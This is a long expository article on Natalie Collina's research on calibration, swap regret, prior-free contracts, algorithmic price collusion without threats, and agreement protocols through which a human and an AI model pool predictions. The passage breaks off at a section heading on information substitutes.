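# Natalie Collina on agreement protocols between humans and AI

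## Who Natalie Collina is, and her work on learning agents in games, contracts and pricing

Natalie Collina is a computer scientist who studies how learning algorithms behave when they interact repeatedly with people or other algorithms that have their own aims. Her work draws on machine learning and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's choices. With Surbhi Goel, Aaron Roth and other co-authors, she has developed agreement protocols, procedures in which a human and an AI model exchange predictions until their predictions nearly match. She has also studied when competition among AI providers can serve a user even if no provider fully shares the user's aims. Both lines of work use tools that she and her co-authors had already applied to contracts, forecasts and prices.

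### Career and stated aims

Collina graduated from Princeton in 2019, worked as a software engineer at Google until 2021, then began a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania under Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth. In the spring of 2026 she was in her fifth year there and looking for a faculty post. Her CV lists an IBM PhD fellowship, selection for MIT's 2024 Rising Stars in electrical engineering and computer science, and two internships with the economics and computation group at Microsoft Research. At the 2025 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, a paper on swap regret that she wrote with five colleagues won both the best paper award and the award for a paper with a student lead author. Authors in her field usually sign in alphabetical order, so the order of names on most of these papers doesn't show who did what.

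In a CV from the spring of 2025, Collina said she studied the strategic properties of learning algorithms and the incentives that arise when people deploy AI models in repeated interactions. Her later CV says she aims to understand when "cooperation, alignment, or collusion emerge" in systems of humans and AI. For *Learning and Incentives in Human-AI Interaction*, a talk at New York University in April 2026, Collina (2026) added instability to the bad outcomes she wants to explain. In *Learning and Incentives in Human–AI Collaboration*, an MIT seminar the previous autumn, Collina (2025) began by asking the audience to picture a doctor who consults an AI about a diagnosis. Even if the AI shares the doctor's goal, each may know things the other does not, and they may start from different beliefs.

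### The concepts

A forecaster is calibrated when forecasts match frequencies, so that, for example, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where half the days are wet, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Squared error, the average of the squared gap between prediction and outcome, can distinguish this forecaster from a more informative one. If a wet day counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, the constant forecast has a squared error of 0.25. A calibrated forecaster who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest has a squared error of 0.09.

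Collina's papers mostly allow an arbitrary sequence of cases, whereas statisticians often assume that the cases come from a fixed distribution. An adversary who knows the forecaster's method may even pick the cases day by day, trying to make it fail. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can approach calibration even against such an adversary.

Utility is a number for how much a party wants an outcome, and regret measures the utility lost compared with some simpler alternative. External regret compares the whole record with one fixed choice, while swap regret makes the comparison separately for each choice actually made. Suppose a commuter takes the bridge on ten days and the ferry on ten others. On the bridge days, the bridge was clear four times, the tunnel would have been clear six times, and the ferry did not run. On the ferry days, the ferry was always on time,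 and the bridge and tunnel were both jammed. The commuter had 14 good trips, and the best single route, the ferry every day, would have given only 10, so there is no external regret. Replacing every bridge trip with the tunnel would have gained two good trips, so the swap regret is two. A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, whatever the other side does. Such algorithms exist for both kinds of regret.

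A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Parties with a common prior start from the same distribution and know that they do. If two doctors with a common prior both put the probability of a disease at 1% and then see the same test result, they must arrive at the same revised probability.

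A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. If two drivers reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, it is an equilibrium for either driver to cross while the other waits. A driver who commits by starting across first determines which equilibrium they reach, because the other's best response is then to wait. In what economists call a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. Deploying an algorithm that others can observe is this kind of commitment.

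### Contracts without a common prior

*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) applied these ideas to principal–agent problems, in which a principal commits to a policy and an agent then acts on it. In one example, a university endowment must choose a payment rule for a hedge fund it hires. The endowment wants high returns after fees, while the fund wants high fees after costs. The other example is persuasion, where the principal controls information instead of money. A drug company wants as many approvals as possible and helps design the trial that a regulator will use to judge its drug.

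The textbook solution assumes a common prior, and a standard example with a prosecutor and a judge shows how much it depends on that assumption. Both put the chance of guilt at 30%. The judge wants the correct verdict, and the prosecutor wants a conviction regardless. With no evidence, the judge acquits. But if the prosecutor commits to an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent, then out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones receive that report. A judge who reads it puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts, so the prosecutor gets 60 convictions although only 30 defendants are guilty. This works only if the judge resolves an exact tie in the prosecutor's favour and holds the prior that the prosecutor assumes. If the judge's prior is 29%, the same report raises it to only about 49%, and the judge convicts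 nobody.

It is hard to see where such a shared belief would come from in a complicated and changing world. Camara and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to do without it in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, and Collina, Roth and Shao built on their approach. The two parties interact over many rounds. In each round, the principal gets a forecast of the unknown state, such as how hard the job will be, and picks the contract that would be best if the forecast were a shared prior. She also recommends the action that would then be the agent's best reply, but the agent may ignore her advice. Afterwards both see the true state.

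The principal's forecasts can replace the prior because they are calibrated. If they were right on average over all the rounds in which she offered a 10% share and recommended hard work, then hard work was the agent's best single action over those rounds. An agent with no swap regret on those rounds must have earned about as much as hard work would have earned, whether or not he followed the advice. So the first condition on the agent is low swap regret, measured separately for each pair of contract and recommendation. The second is that he has no secret information, meaning that within each such group of rounds, his choices must look statistically independent of the state. An agent who best-responds to a common prior satisfies both conditions, as does one who simply follows the recommendations.

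The second condition is restrictive, because real agents often know more than the people who hire them. Collina and colleagues proved that they could not simply drop it. In a simple contract setting, for any mechanism that allows an agent to achieve low swap regret, some agent does so and still leaves the principal with regret that never shrinks. When both conditions hold, the principal earns nearly as much as under the best fixed contract, even accounting for how the agent would have behaved under that contract.

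Their own additions concern efficiency and ties. Full calibration requires forecasts to be unbiased for every possible forecast value, and the number of values at least doubles with each added state of the world, so 20 states mean about a million values. The principal's forecasts have to be unbiased only on groups of rounds defined by the contract she would offer and the action she would expect, and the number of groups grows only with the number of contracts times the number of actions.

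Suppose that working costs the agent 20 and produces 100, while shirking costs and produces nothing. The principal would like to pay him a share of exactly 20%, but that creates a tie between working and shirking, so he may well shirk. If she pays 22%, he clearly prefers to work, and she keeps 78 instead of 80. Collina, Roth and Shao proved that a small increase like this can always break ties in linear contracts, which pay a fixed share of the value produced, and that a similar adjustment works for persuasion with two states. In some other games no such adjustment exists, so they assume that the agent will not harm the principal for little or no gain of his own.

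The guarantees become useful only after many rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the principal's average regret after T rounds falls as T^(−1/8) for linear contracts and T^(−1/10) for two-state persuasion, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds for contracts and 1,024 times as many for persuasion. An endowment that renegotiates once a year would benefit little, but an automated system that contracts thousands of times a day might benefit more.

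Forecasts against an arbitrary sequence are never perfectly calibrated, so it matters how one measures the shortfall. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups the days by forecast and adds up the bias in each group, but it can jump when the forecasts barely change. If it rains on 50 days out of 100 and the forecast is always 50%, calibration is perfect and the total error is 0. Changing the forecast to 50.1% on the wet days and 49.9% on the dry ones raises the error to 49.9. Błasiok and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, proposed instead measuring how far the forecasts are from the nearest perfectly calibrated ones, which in this example is at most 0.1 in total. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives a similar example, in which forecasts of 1/2 + δ and 1/2 − δ for fair coin flips are only δ away from a constant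 1/2, which is calibrated.

Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, proved that some forecaster keeps this distance to the order of √T over T days, and that none can do better than the order of T^(1/3). Their forecaster was the solution of an extremely large game. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration*, replaced it with a short algorithm. The algorithm uses a grid of m + 1 possible forecasts and keeps a running tally of the bias at each. Every day it finds two neighbouring grid points, the lower with a tally of zero or less and the upper with a tally of zero or more, and announces either one. Once the outcome is known, it records whichever of the two was closer to the outcome as that day's forecast. This moves that point's tally towards zero, so no tally ever exceeds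 1 in size, and the recorded forecasts have a total calibration error of at most m + 1. The announced forecasts differ from the recorded ones by at most 1/m a day, or T/m in all. With m = √T, the two bounds add up to 2√T + 1, which for 10,000 days is 201, or about 0.02 per forecast.

### High prices without threats

For more than a century, American law has relied on banning secret deals between sellers to keep prices fair, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). Pricing algorithms make that approach harder to apply because they can drive up prices without the sellers ever meeting. Economists have usually looked for threats instead. In their view, sellers collude when each would punish the other for cutting prices, and any other high price is a sign that somebody is failing to maximise profit. Experiments published in 2020 by Calvano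 and colleagues fit this view, since their algorithms learned to punish. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues showed that the view is incomplete because algorithms can also keep prices high without threats.

Their market has two sellers, who choose prices from a grid of k steps between 0 and 1. The cheaper seller takes the whole market, and equal prices split it. Buyers always buy, so a monopolist would charge 1. If the sellers set prices only once, each wants to undercut the other, and no Nash equilibrium has a price above 2/k, which is 0.02 with 100 steps.

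Suppose the two sellers play many rounds. The first deploys any no-regret algorithm, for example one that gradually shifts weight to the prices that would have earned the most so far. The second sees this and chooses its own pricing policy, which may be as crude as drawing every price from one fixed distribution. The second seller can't use such a policy to threaten the first, because it doesn't react to what the first seller does.

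Suppose the second seller draws prices uniformly between 0 and 1. If the first seller charges x, it makes the sale with probability 1 − x and earns x(1 − x) on average, which is highest at x = 1/2. The no-regret algorithm therefore drifts to a price of about 1/2. The first seller then earns about 1/4 per round and the second about 1/8, so buyers pay about 3/8 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

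The second seller can earn more with a different distribution. Suppose its price exceeds x with probability c/x, for x between c and 1, with the remaining probability c on the top price. The first seller then earns about c at any price in that range, so a little extra probability near 1 is enough to make it choose the highest price at which it still sometimes wins. It loses most rounds at that price, and the second seller's average profit is c·ln(1/c). This profit is largest at c = 1/e, about 0.37, where both sellers earn the same. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same pattern numerically for grids of up to 200 steps, with average prices above 2/3 and approaching 2/e, or about 0.74. The profit they proved is much smaller. Under uniform pricing, the second seller earns at least 6/625 per round, just under 0.01, however fine the grid, even as the competitive price goes to zero.

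The first seller gains too. If the second seller averages a profit of c, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The first seller could therefore have earned an average of at least c²/8 per round by charging c/2 every time. Because its algorithm has no regret, it earns at least nearly that much, so it has little reason to switch the algorithm off.

The result also doesn't depend on who moves first. When the first seller's algorithm has no swap regret and the second uses a suitable fixed distribution, the pair is approximately a Nash equilibrium among all possible algorithms, so neither seller could do noticeably better with a different one, including one that uses threats. In effect, the seller with the fixed distribution has committed to it, and the other seller's algorithm adapts.

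This is awkward for a regulator, who would find no punishments in either program and two sellers who are both optimising. Other researchers had proposed low swap regret as the mark of honest pricing, because prices become competitive when both sellers have it. The first seller can pass that test. The second fails because, in hindsight, it should always have undercut a rival who was charging nearly 1, but all it did was post random prices without responding to anyone. It is unclear whether a court would call that collusion, and the paper suggests only that the definition may have to widen. The paper does show that inspecting one algorithm alone cannot settle the question, since two sellers who both run common no-regret methods, such as multiplicative weights, reach competitive prices in this market, while one of them facing a fixed price distribution does not. The model is simple, with two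 sellers who see each other's full price distributions and buyers who always buy. High prices also persist in a version where the more expensive seller keeps some customers, as long as buyers are sensitive enough to price.

In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) studied how a learner can choose the best algorithm to commit to when it knows only a list of possible opponents and the probability of each, and the actual opponent will study and exploit its choice. They represented each algorithm by its "menu", the set of long-run patterns of joint play that an opponent could bring about against it, which turns the search over algorithms into a geometry problem. They can construct the best no-regret algorithm in polynomial time. Without the no-regret restriction, their method is fast only for small games or short lists of opponents, and they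 proved that a key step in it is NP-hard in general. However, they found an efficient algorithm for maximising the learner's payoff against the worst opponent on the list.

Throughout this work, agents only have to keep their regret low or their forecasts nearly calibrated, rather than know the prior and compute the best reply to it as perfectly rational textbook agents do. An ordinary algorithm can meet either condition without knowing any distribution, and an observer who knows the payoffs can check this against the record of play. Collina's papers on alignment relax the same assumption of perfect rationality. The classical theorem that rational people cannot agree to disagree requires perfect Bayesians with a common prior, and she and her co-authors ask how much of it still holds when the human and the model only have to be calibrated during their conversation.

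## Tractable Agreement Protocols: how a human and a model come to agree

The example of a doctor who consults an AI also motivates Collina's agreement protocols. In the version Goel (2025) gave in a talk, *Collaborative Prediction via Tractable Agreement Protocols*, the doctor can see the patient's appearance and manner, while the model has learned from medical journals and has records from other hospitals. Neither can easily share all this information, because the doctor has no time to read what the model was trained on and a patient's reaction to touch is hard to turn into data. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) therefore let the two exchange only predictions, such as "40% likely to be pneumonia". They proved that if both sides meet a calibration condition, their predictions soon come close together on most cases and are more accurate than either side's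 initial predictions. The paper appeared at the 2025 ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing.

### From Aumann to Aaronson

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge is a strong requirement because both people must know both probabilities, know that they both know them, and so on without end.

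One of Aumann's examples, recast for a doctor and a model, shows the difference. Patients come in four equally common types, A, B, C and D, and types A and D have the disease. The doctor can tell only whether a patient belongs to the pair A–B or the pair C–D. The model can recognise type D but cannot tell the other three apart. When a type A patient comes in, the doctor's probability of disease is 1/2, as it would be for any patient, and the model's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, and they still disagree. The theorem still holds because the numbers are not common knowledge. Given the model's information, the patient could be type C, and then the doctor would not know whether the model's number was 1/3 or 1.

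The doctor and the model now speak in turn. The model learns nothing from the doctor's "1/2". It answers "1/3", and the doctor learns that the patient is not type D. If the patient were type C, she would now say 0, so when she says "1/2" again, the model can rule out type C and moves to 1/2 as well.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the two share a prior and each can distinguish only finitely many situations. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that agreement may take a long time. For any number n, there is a case in which both sides repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n.

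Aaronson (2005) showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two Bayesians with a common prior who keep announcing their current estimates will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. This limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows. However, the probability is measured under their shared prior, so the guarantee may not hold if that prior is wrong.

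All three results require perfect Bayesians, who behave very differently from most people. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies with 90%. Aaronson pointed out that if both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. He also showed how agents with limited computing power could imitate such a conversation, but this takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. Aumann had already noticed that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic errors.

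### The protocol and its calibration condition

Collina and colleagues replaced the single conversation with a long series of them. Each "day" is one case, such as a patient. The doctor and the model each look at their own information, and the model announces a prediction between 0 and 1. The doctor replies with hers, the model answers with a new one, and they alternate until two successive predictions differ by less than ε. If ε is 0.05, a conversation might run 0.40, 0.70, 0.62, 0.65 and end. Both then learn the outcome, 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not, and move to the next case. As in Collina's earlier work, the cases can come in any sequence.

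Both parties must be conversation-calibrated. For the doctor, this means that in every round, and for every pair of values v and v′, the outcomes average v over the days on which she predicts v just after the model predicts v′. Ordinary calibration is easier to satisfy. Suppose the doctor predicts 80% in her first reply on 100 days, and 80 of those patients turn out to be ill, so she is calibrated on those days. But suppose the model had just predicted 50% on 50 of those days, when 35 patients were ill, and 90% on the other 50, when 45 were ill. The true frequencies were 70% and 90%, so she is not conversation-calibrated, because she ignored the information in the model's prediction.

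The condition is still much weaker than Bayesian rationality. A Bayesian's prediction has to be right on average given everything she has seen, including the patient's details and the whole conversation. If each message falls into one of ten bands, there are ten billion possible conversations of ten messages, but conversation calibration checks only 100 groups of days in each round. A doctor who forgets everything in the conversation except the last message can satisfy the condition without a prior. A Bayesian with a correct prior also satisfies it, apart from chance fluctuations, however the other party behaves.

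### Why long disagreement cannot last

Suppose that on 100 days the model predicts 0.5 and the doctor replies with 0.8. Because she is conversation-calibrated, 80 of the outcomes are 1. The model's predictions have a total squared error of 100 × 0.5² = 25, and hers have 80 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8² = 16. The difference of 9 is the number of days times the square of the gap between the two predictions, 100 × 0.3². This formula holds for any pair of predictions, so a calibrated reply that differs from the previous message always has a lower squared error.

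If the two still disagree by at least ε on at least a fraction δ of all days, the next message lowers the average squared error by at least about ε²δ. The average starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times. The exact theorem says that on a fraction 1 − δ of the days, the parties reach ε-agreement within K rounds, where

K ≤ 1/(ε²δ − β(T)).

A round is one message. The term β(T) accounts for imperfect calibration and for sorting the other party's predictions into bands, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of days T grows.

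The same argument also gives a lower bound on the gain in accuracy. If at least a fraction δ of the days reach round k, the average squared error after k rounds is lower than both parties' starting errors by at least k(ε²δ − β(T)). With ε = δ = 0.1 and plenty of data, each round lowers the average squared error by at least 0.001, so if a tenth of the conversations last 50 rounds, the error averaged over all days drops by at least 0.05. Long conversations are therefore a sign that the parties are learning a lot from each other. But the parties can agree without having learned all they could, a problem that *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) addresses.

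The argument works only if both the model and the doctor are calibrated. If only the model is, its message still improves on the doctor's last one, but her next reply can undo the gain, and then nothing limits how long they disagree.

### Turning a model into a conversation partner

An algorithm can ensure that the model meets its half of the condition. Collina and colleagues start from any predictive model, however it was trained, and use its prediction as the first message. For later rounds, they keep a simple forecaster for each combination of round number and range containing the doctor's last prediction. If the doctor has just said 72% in round 2, the forecaster for "round 3, after a reply in the low seventies" produces the next message. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm updates every forecaster it used that day.

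Each forecaster runs the short grid algorithm that Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues had designed to keep distance to calibration small. That algorithm works against any sequence of outcomes, so the converted model is approximately conversation-calibrated whatever the doctor says. Over T days, the bands are T^(−1/3) wide, so a million days gives 100 bands of one percentage point each.

This algorithm uses the patient's data only for its first message. Its later messages depend only on the doctor's last prediction and on what happened in earlier cases where she made a similar one, so the model's knowledge of the patient affects them only as far as the doctor's replies reflect it. This is enough for the theorem, although a practical system should probably use the patient's data throughout.

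### Recommending actions instead of probabilities

Doctors more often choose a treatment than state a probability. In another version of the protocol, each party privately predicts the outcome and announces only the action that would be best if that prediction were right. The model therefore needs the doctor's utility function, which specifies how good each treatment would be for each condition. The conversation stops when each party calculates, from its own prediction, that the other's action is within ε of the best.

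The calibration condition now requires each side to make private predictions that are right on average for each pair consisting of the other side's last action and its own reply. The proof uses average utility instead of squared error. If the doctor thinks her treatment is better than the model's by more than ε, and her predictions are unbiased on those days, then switching to hers gains more than ε on average. The gain per round is about εδ instead of ε²δ, so the number of rounds grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

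Collina and colleagues state the limit as 1/(2εδ − γ(T)) + 1 rounds, where γ(T) again shrinks to zero. With ε = δ = 0.1, this approaches 51. A gain of εδ per round by itself implies only a limit about twice as high, which matches the looser limit of 1/(εδ) + 1, or 101 rounds, that they give in a corollary. Neither limit depends on the number of possible conditions, though with more conditions the parties need more days of data.

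Announcing actions can also hide useful information. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Collina co-wrote, gives an example in which each party holds some of the clues to a yes-or-no question. In one case, Alice's clues put the chance of "yes" at 70%. Bob's clue lowers it to 55%, and all the clues together lower it to 45%, so the right answer is "no". If they exchange probabilities, Alice hears "55%", works out Bob's clue and reaches 45%. If they exchange only answers, Alice says "yes" and so does Bob. Bob would have said "yes" whatever his clue was, so Alice learns nothing and they agree on the wrong answer. In this example, that happens a quarter of the time.

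### Several quantities, more parties and single conversations

When the parties predict d quantities at once, such as the probabilities of ten different diagnoses, they agree once all d pairs of numbers are within ε. Collina and colleagues ask for conversation calibration on each quantity separately, because full calibration for every possible list of predictions would require a number of checks that grows exponentially with d. The total squared error can be as high as d, so the limit on rounds becomes d/(ε²δ − β(T)), which is ten times as many for ten diagnoses as for one.

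With n parties, one acts as a hub. The hub must be conversation-calibrated towards each of the others, and the others only towards the hub. Once everyone is within ε/2 of the hub, any two parties are within ε of each other. The formal theorem bounds the total number of messages by about 4n/(ε²δ) when data are plentiful. Since an algorithm can be the hub, a panel of doctors would not have to be calibrated towards one another.

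The results also cover a single conversation, as the older theorems did, if both parties are Bayesians who know the distribution that the cases come from. If they discussed many cases from that distribution, as Bayesians they would be conversation-calibrated, so most of the conversations would be short. They would learn nothing new from earlier cases, so the first conversation is as likely to be long as any other. It must therefore be short with high probability. This gives a limit of 3/(ε²δ) messages for one quantity, which matches Aaronson's up to a constant factor, and a new limit of 3/(2εδ) + 1 messages for Bayesians who announce only actions.

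### How many rounds, and how many cases

If ε and δ are both 0.1, predictions must be within ten percentage points of each other on nine days in ten, which is not very demanding. With enough data to bring β(T) down to half of ε²δ, the limit for predictions is 2/(ε²δ), or 2,000 rounds. The matching limit for actions is 101 rounds. Both limits are more messages than any doctor would exchange about a patient.

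These are worst-case limits, and ordinary conversations should be much shorter. The proof counts only the smallest possible improvement in each round, while a gap of 0.3 on every day would cut the average error by 0.09 in one step. It also assumes that the error starts at 1, which would mean every prediction was confidently wrong. A model that always predicted 50% would start at 0.25, and the accuracy inequality then lowers the limit with unlimited data from 1,000 rounds to 250. Still, the general dependence on ε can hardly be improved. Aaronson constructed cases in which two Bayesians who announce their estimates need almost 1/ε² messages, and the new theorem covers these cases because Bayesians are conversation-calibrated.

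The amount of data required is a bigger obstacle. If both sides use the grid algorithm, the number of cases needed before the 2,000-round limit applies grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is 10⁹ at these settings. A hospital network with 10,000 cases a day would take about 270 years to see that many, and the constant in the proof raises the requirement to about 10¹³ cases. Relaxing ε and δ to 0.2 lowers the limit to 250 rounds and divides the number of cases by 512. For agreement on actions, the requirement grows only as 1/(ε²δ²), but it also grows with the cube of the number of outcomes and the fifth power of the number of actions. With two outcomes and four treatments, it is roughly 80 million cases at the original settings, before constants and a logarithmic factor.

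These numbers, too, are large enough to hold even if an adversary picks the cases, and they should be far smaller for a stable stream of patients. But the protocol also assumes that both parties learn every outcome before the next case. In medicine the outcome may take months to appear, and for some patients nobody ever learns it.

### Do people meet the condition?

An algorithm can calibrate the model, but the doctor has to calibrate herself, and her average reply provides a simple check on whether she does. If the model is calibrated, 30% of the patients for whom it predicts a 30% chance of illness are ill. A conversation-calibrated doctor's replies to that prediction must therefore also average 30%, even though she will go higher for some patients and lower for others. If she habitually discounts the model and her replies average 22%, she is not conversation-calibrated.

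Radiologists seem to make this kind of mistake. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experimental study of how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions. They also treated those predictions as independent of what they already knew, when the two partly overlapped. Both errors can bias a reply in a way that depends on the AI's message, and conversation calibration rules out such bias.

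Other evidence on whether people listen to advice is more encouraging. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI, and 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI or a human expert. With a weight of 0.55, someone who starts at 40 and sees a recommendation of 60 ends at 51. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust one source more than another. People's forecasts became more accurate on average after the advice. The protocol needs this improvement in each round, but the improvement doesn't make people calibrated, because the right weight depends on how accurate the advice is and how much of it the person already knew.

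A direct test would record each AI prediction, the person's reply and the outcome, group the cases by prediction and reply, and compare the replies in each group with how often the outcome occurred. With ten bands each for predictions and replies, there would be 100 groups for the first reply, so a few thousand cases would be enough to detect large biases.

Shi and colleagues ran a test of this sort on language models instead of people. Two copies of a model each saw half the squares of a small maze and had to agree on every move. Three of the four models tested did no better when they stated their probabilities than when they named only a move. Shi and colleagues then used 100 other mazes to fit a correction that adjusted each stated probability based on the previous message. After four rounds, the corrected messages at least doubled the average success rate for all four models and had much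 lower calibration error.

Part of this gain arose because the right move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left worked about as well as the correction, while for GPT-5 the correction did slightly better. A more controlled experiment with small neural networks supports the theory better. Shi and colleagues deliberately made the networks' messages overconfident and pulled them towards whatever the other side had just said. A correction that took the previous message into account restored nearly all of the lost performance. People who defer too much to an AI have the second bias. In principle, one could fit the same kind of correction to a doctor's stated probabilities, given enough of her past cases.

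## Collaborative Prediction: when agreement pools knowledge, and what this offers AI oversight

Two parties can agree and still miss an answer they could have worked out together. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a separate fair coin flip, and the outcome is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, so both announce 1/2. They agree at once, both are conversation-calibrated, and their squared error is 0.25. If they had shared their flips, it would have been 0.

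A small change to the example lets them succeed. Suppose Alice's flip shifts the odds slightly by itself, so that her first prediction is 51% after a 1 and 49% after a 0. Bob can now infer her flip from her prediction and combine it with his own flip. Shi and colleagues proved a general version for a chain of clues, each of which makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier ones. If Bayesians exchange exact probabilities, and no two combinations of clues give the same probability, each message adds one clue until the last speaker's prediction reflects them all.

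### The weak learning condition

In *Collaborative Prediction*, which appeared at the 2026 ACM-SIAM Symposium on Discrete Algorithms, Collina and five colleagues asked when agreement pools the parties' knowledge. They gave each party a class of prediction rules that use only its own data, such as all linear formulas over a doctor's observations or over a model's records. A joint class contains rules that use both sets of data. The goal is for the final predictions to have no external regret against the joint class, meaning that their squared error is nearly as low as that of the best rule in the class, even though neither party sees the other's data.

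Their weak learning condition links the three classes. It requires that whenever the best joint rule beats the best constant guess by a margin γ in squared error, at least one party has a rule of its own that beats the constant guess by a smaller margin w(γ). This must hold for every possible distribution of cases. The coin flips violate the condition if the joint class contains the rule "predict 1 if the flips differ", because that rule beats the constant guess by 0.25 and neither party can beat the constant guess alone.

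The parties must also have no conversation swap regret, which is a stricter condition than calibration. On days when the model predicts 40% and the doctor replies 60%, conversation calibration requires 60% of the patients to be ill. To have no conversation swap regret, the doctor must also be unable to improve on those predictions using her own data. If a rule based on the patients' breathing would have predicted better than a flat 60% on those days, she fails the condition because she didn't use something she knew.

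The central theorem is that if a single sequence of predictions has no swap regret against either party's class, it has no external regret against the joint class, provided the weak learning condition holds. Suppose some joint rule did better than the constant prediction of 60% on the days when that prediction was made. By the weak learning condition, one party would then have a rule of its own that also beat the constant, which contradicts the absence of swap regret. The same holds for every other prediction, so no joint rule can do better overall. Collina and her co-authors call this a boosting theorem, after the machine learning technique of building an accurate predictor from rules only slightly better than guessing.

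### From agreement to a shared prediction

Alice and Bob can get the single sequence through conversation. If Alice has no swap regret against her class, Bob has none against his, and they make the same predictions, then those predictions have no swap regret against either class. But they may agree in round 3 on one day and in round 12 on another, and a sequence that combines different rounds can lose the guarantee. The new protocol therefore continues every conversation for a fixed number of rounds, K. With K = 1,000 and plenty of data, at least one round must have at most 5% of its predictions differ by 0.1 or more from those in the round before. The boosting theorem applies to that round, and later rounds cannot raise the squared error by much.

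Each party can run the protocol with an ordinary learning algorithm that has no external regret against its own class. A known conversion turns this into an algorithm with no swap regret. The party runs separate copies of the converted algorithm, much as the model in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* ran separate forecasters, but these copies use the party's own data in every round.

This works for a model, but a doctor can hand the job to an algorithm only if she can write down what she observes. Otherwise she has to meet the condition herself, which is harder than staying calibrated because she must also get as much from her observations as the rules in her class could.

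### Why bounded linear rules qualify

A joint linear rule is the sum of a part that uses Alice's data, a part that uses Bob's, and a constant. If it beats the best constant guess by γ, its covariance with the outcome is at least γ/2, so one of the two parts has a covariance of at least γ/4. That part may still predict badly alone, because it can contain large swings that the other part was cancelling. Scaling it down fixes this, because the benefit shrinks in proportion to the scale while the harm from the swings shrinks with its square. If neither part exceeds C in size, the best scale improves on the constant guess by at least γ²/(16C²). With γ = 0.1 and C = 1, this is about 0.0006, which is small but enough for the theorem.

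The same argument covers other bounded rules that add a function of Alice's data to a function of Bob's, but not the modulo-2 rule, which can't be written as such a sum. The best additive rule for the two coin flips always predicts 1/2, so the guarantee holds there but is useless.

Another example shows why the rules have to be bounded. Suppose Alice's instrument records only background noise, while Bob's records the same noise plus a tenth of the signal they want to predict. If the noise and the signal vary equally, Bob's best linear rule removes about 1% of the squared error and Alice's removes none. Yet subtracting her reading from his and multiplying by ten gives the signal exactly. As the signal in Bob's reading gets fainter, the multiplier has to grow and his best rule alone removes less of the error. Without a bound on the multiplier, therefore, no fixed w would work.

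The guarantee improves very slowly with longer conversations. For linear rules, the excess error the theorem allows falls as 1/K^(1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. Even with unlimited data and C at its smallest permitted value of 1/2, the bound drops below 0.25 only after about 4 billion rounds. Always predicting 50% for a yes-or-no outcome already gives an error of 0.25. Goel described the two papers in her talk as a "practical foundation" for systems that pool knowledge through interaction. The algorithms are efficient in that their running time grows moderately, but the proven bounds are far too loose for a hospital to use them to estimate how long a useful conversation would be.

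### What the protocol cannot do without

Three lower bounds in *Collaborative Prediction* show that the main ingredients are necessary. One shows that interaction is necessary, which the noisy instruments illustrate. Alice's best guess is the same every day, so no formula that combines her guess with Bob's can subtract her noise. In a conversation, she can compare days when Bob made the same prediction. If he announces his predictions precisely enough, his readings on those days were nearly equal, so a lower reading on her instrument means a stronger signal.

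Low external regret against each party's class is also not enough. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a coin flip again, but the outcome is now the average of the two. If they always announce Alice's best prediction, which is 1/4 or 3/4, they are off by 1/4 every time. Bob's best rule has the same error, so these predictions have no external regret against either class, even though adding half of each flip would predict the outcome perfectly. They do have swap regret, because on the days when they say 1/4, Alice's flip was 0 and half of Bob's flip would have been exactly right.

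The weak learning condition is necessary for this method of proof. If it fails, there are cases where pooled data help but neither party alone can improve on a constant guess. Announcing that constant then leaves no swap regret against either party but positive external regret against the joint class, as with the modulo-2 outcome. Other protocols may still work in such cases. For example, Alice could tell Bob her flip.

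### Comparison with information substitutes

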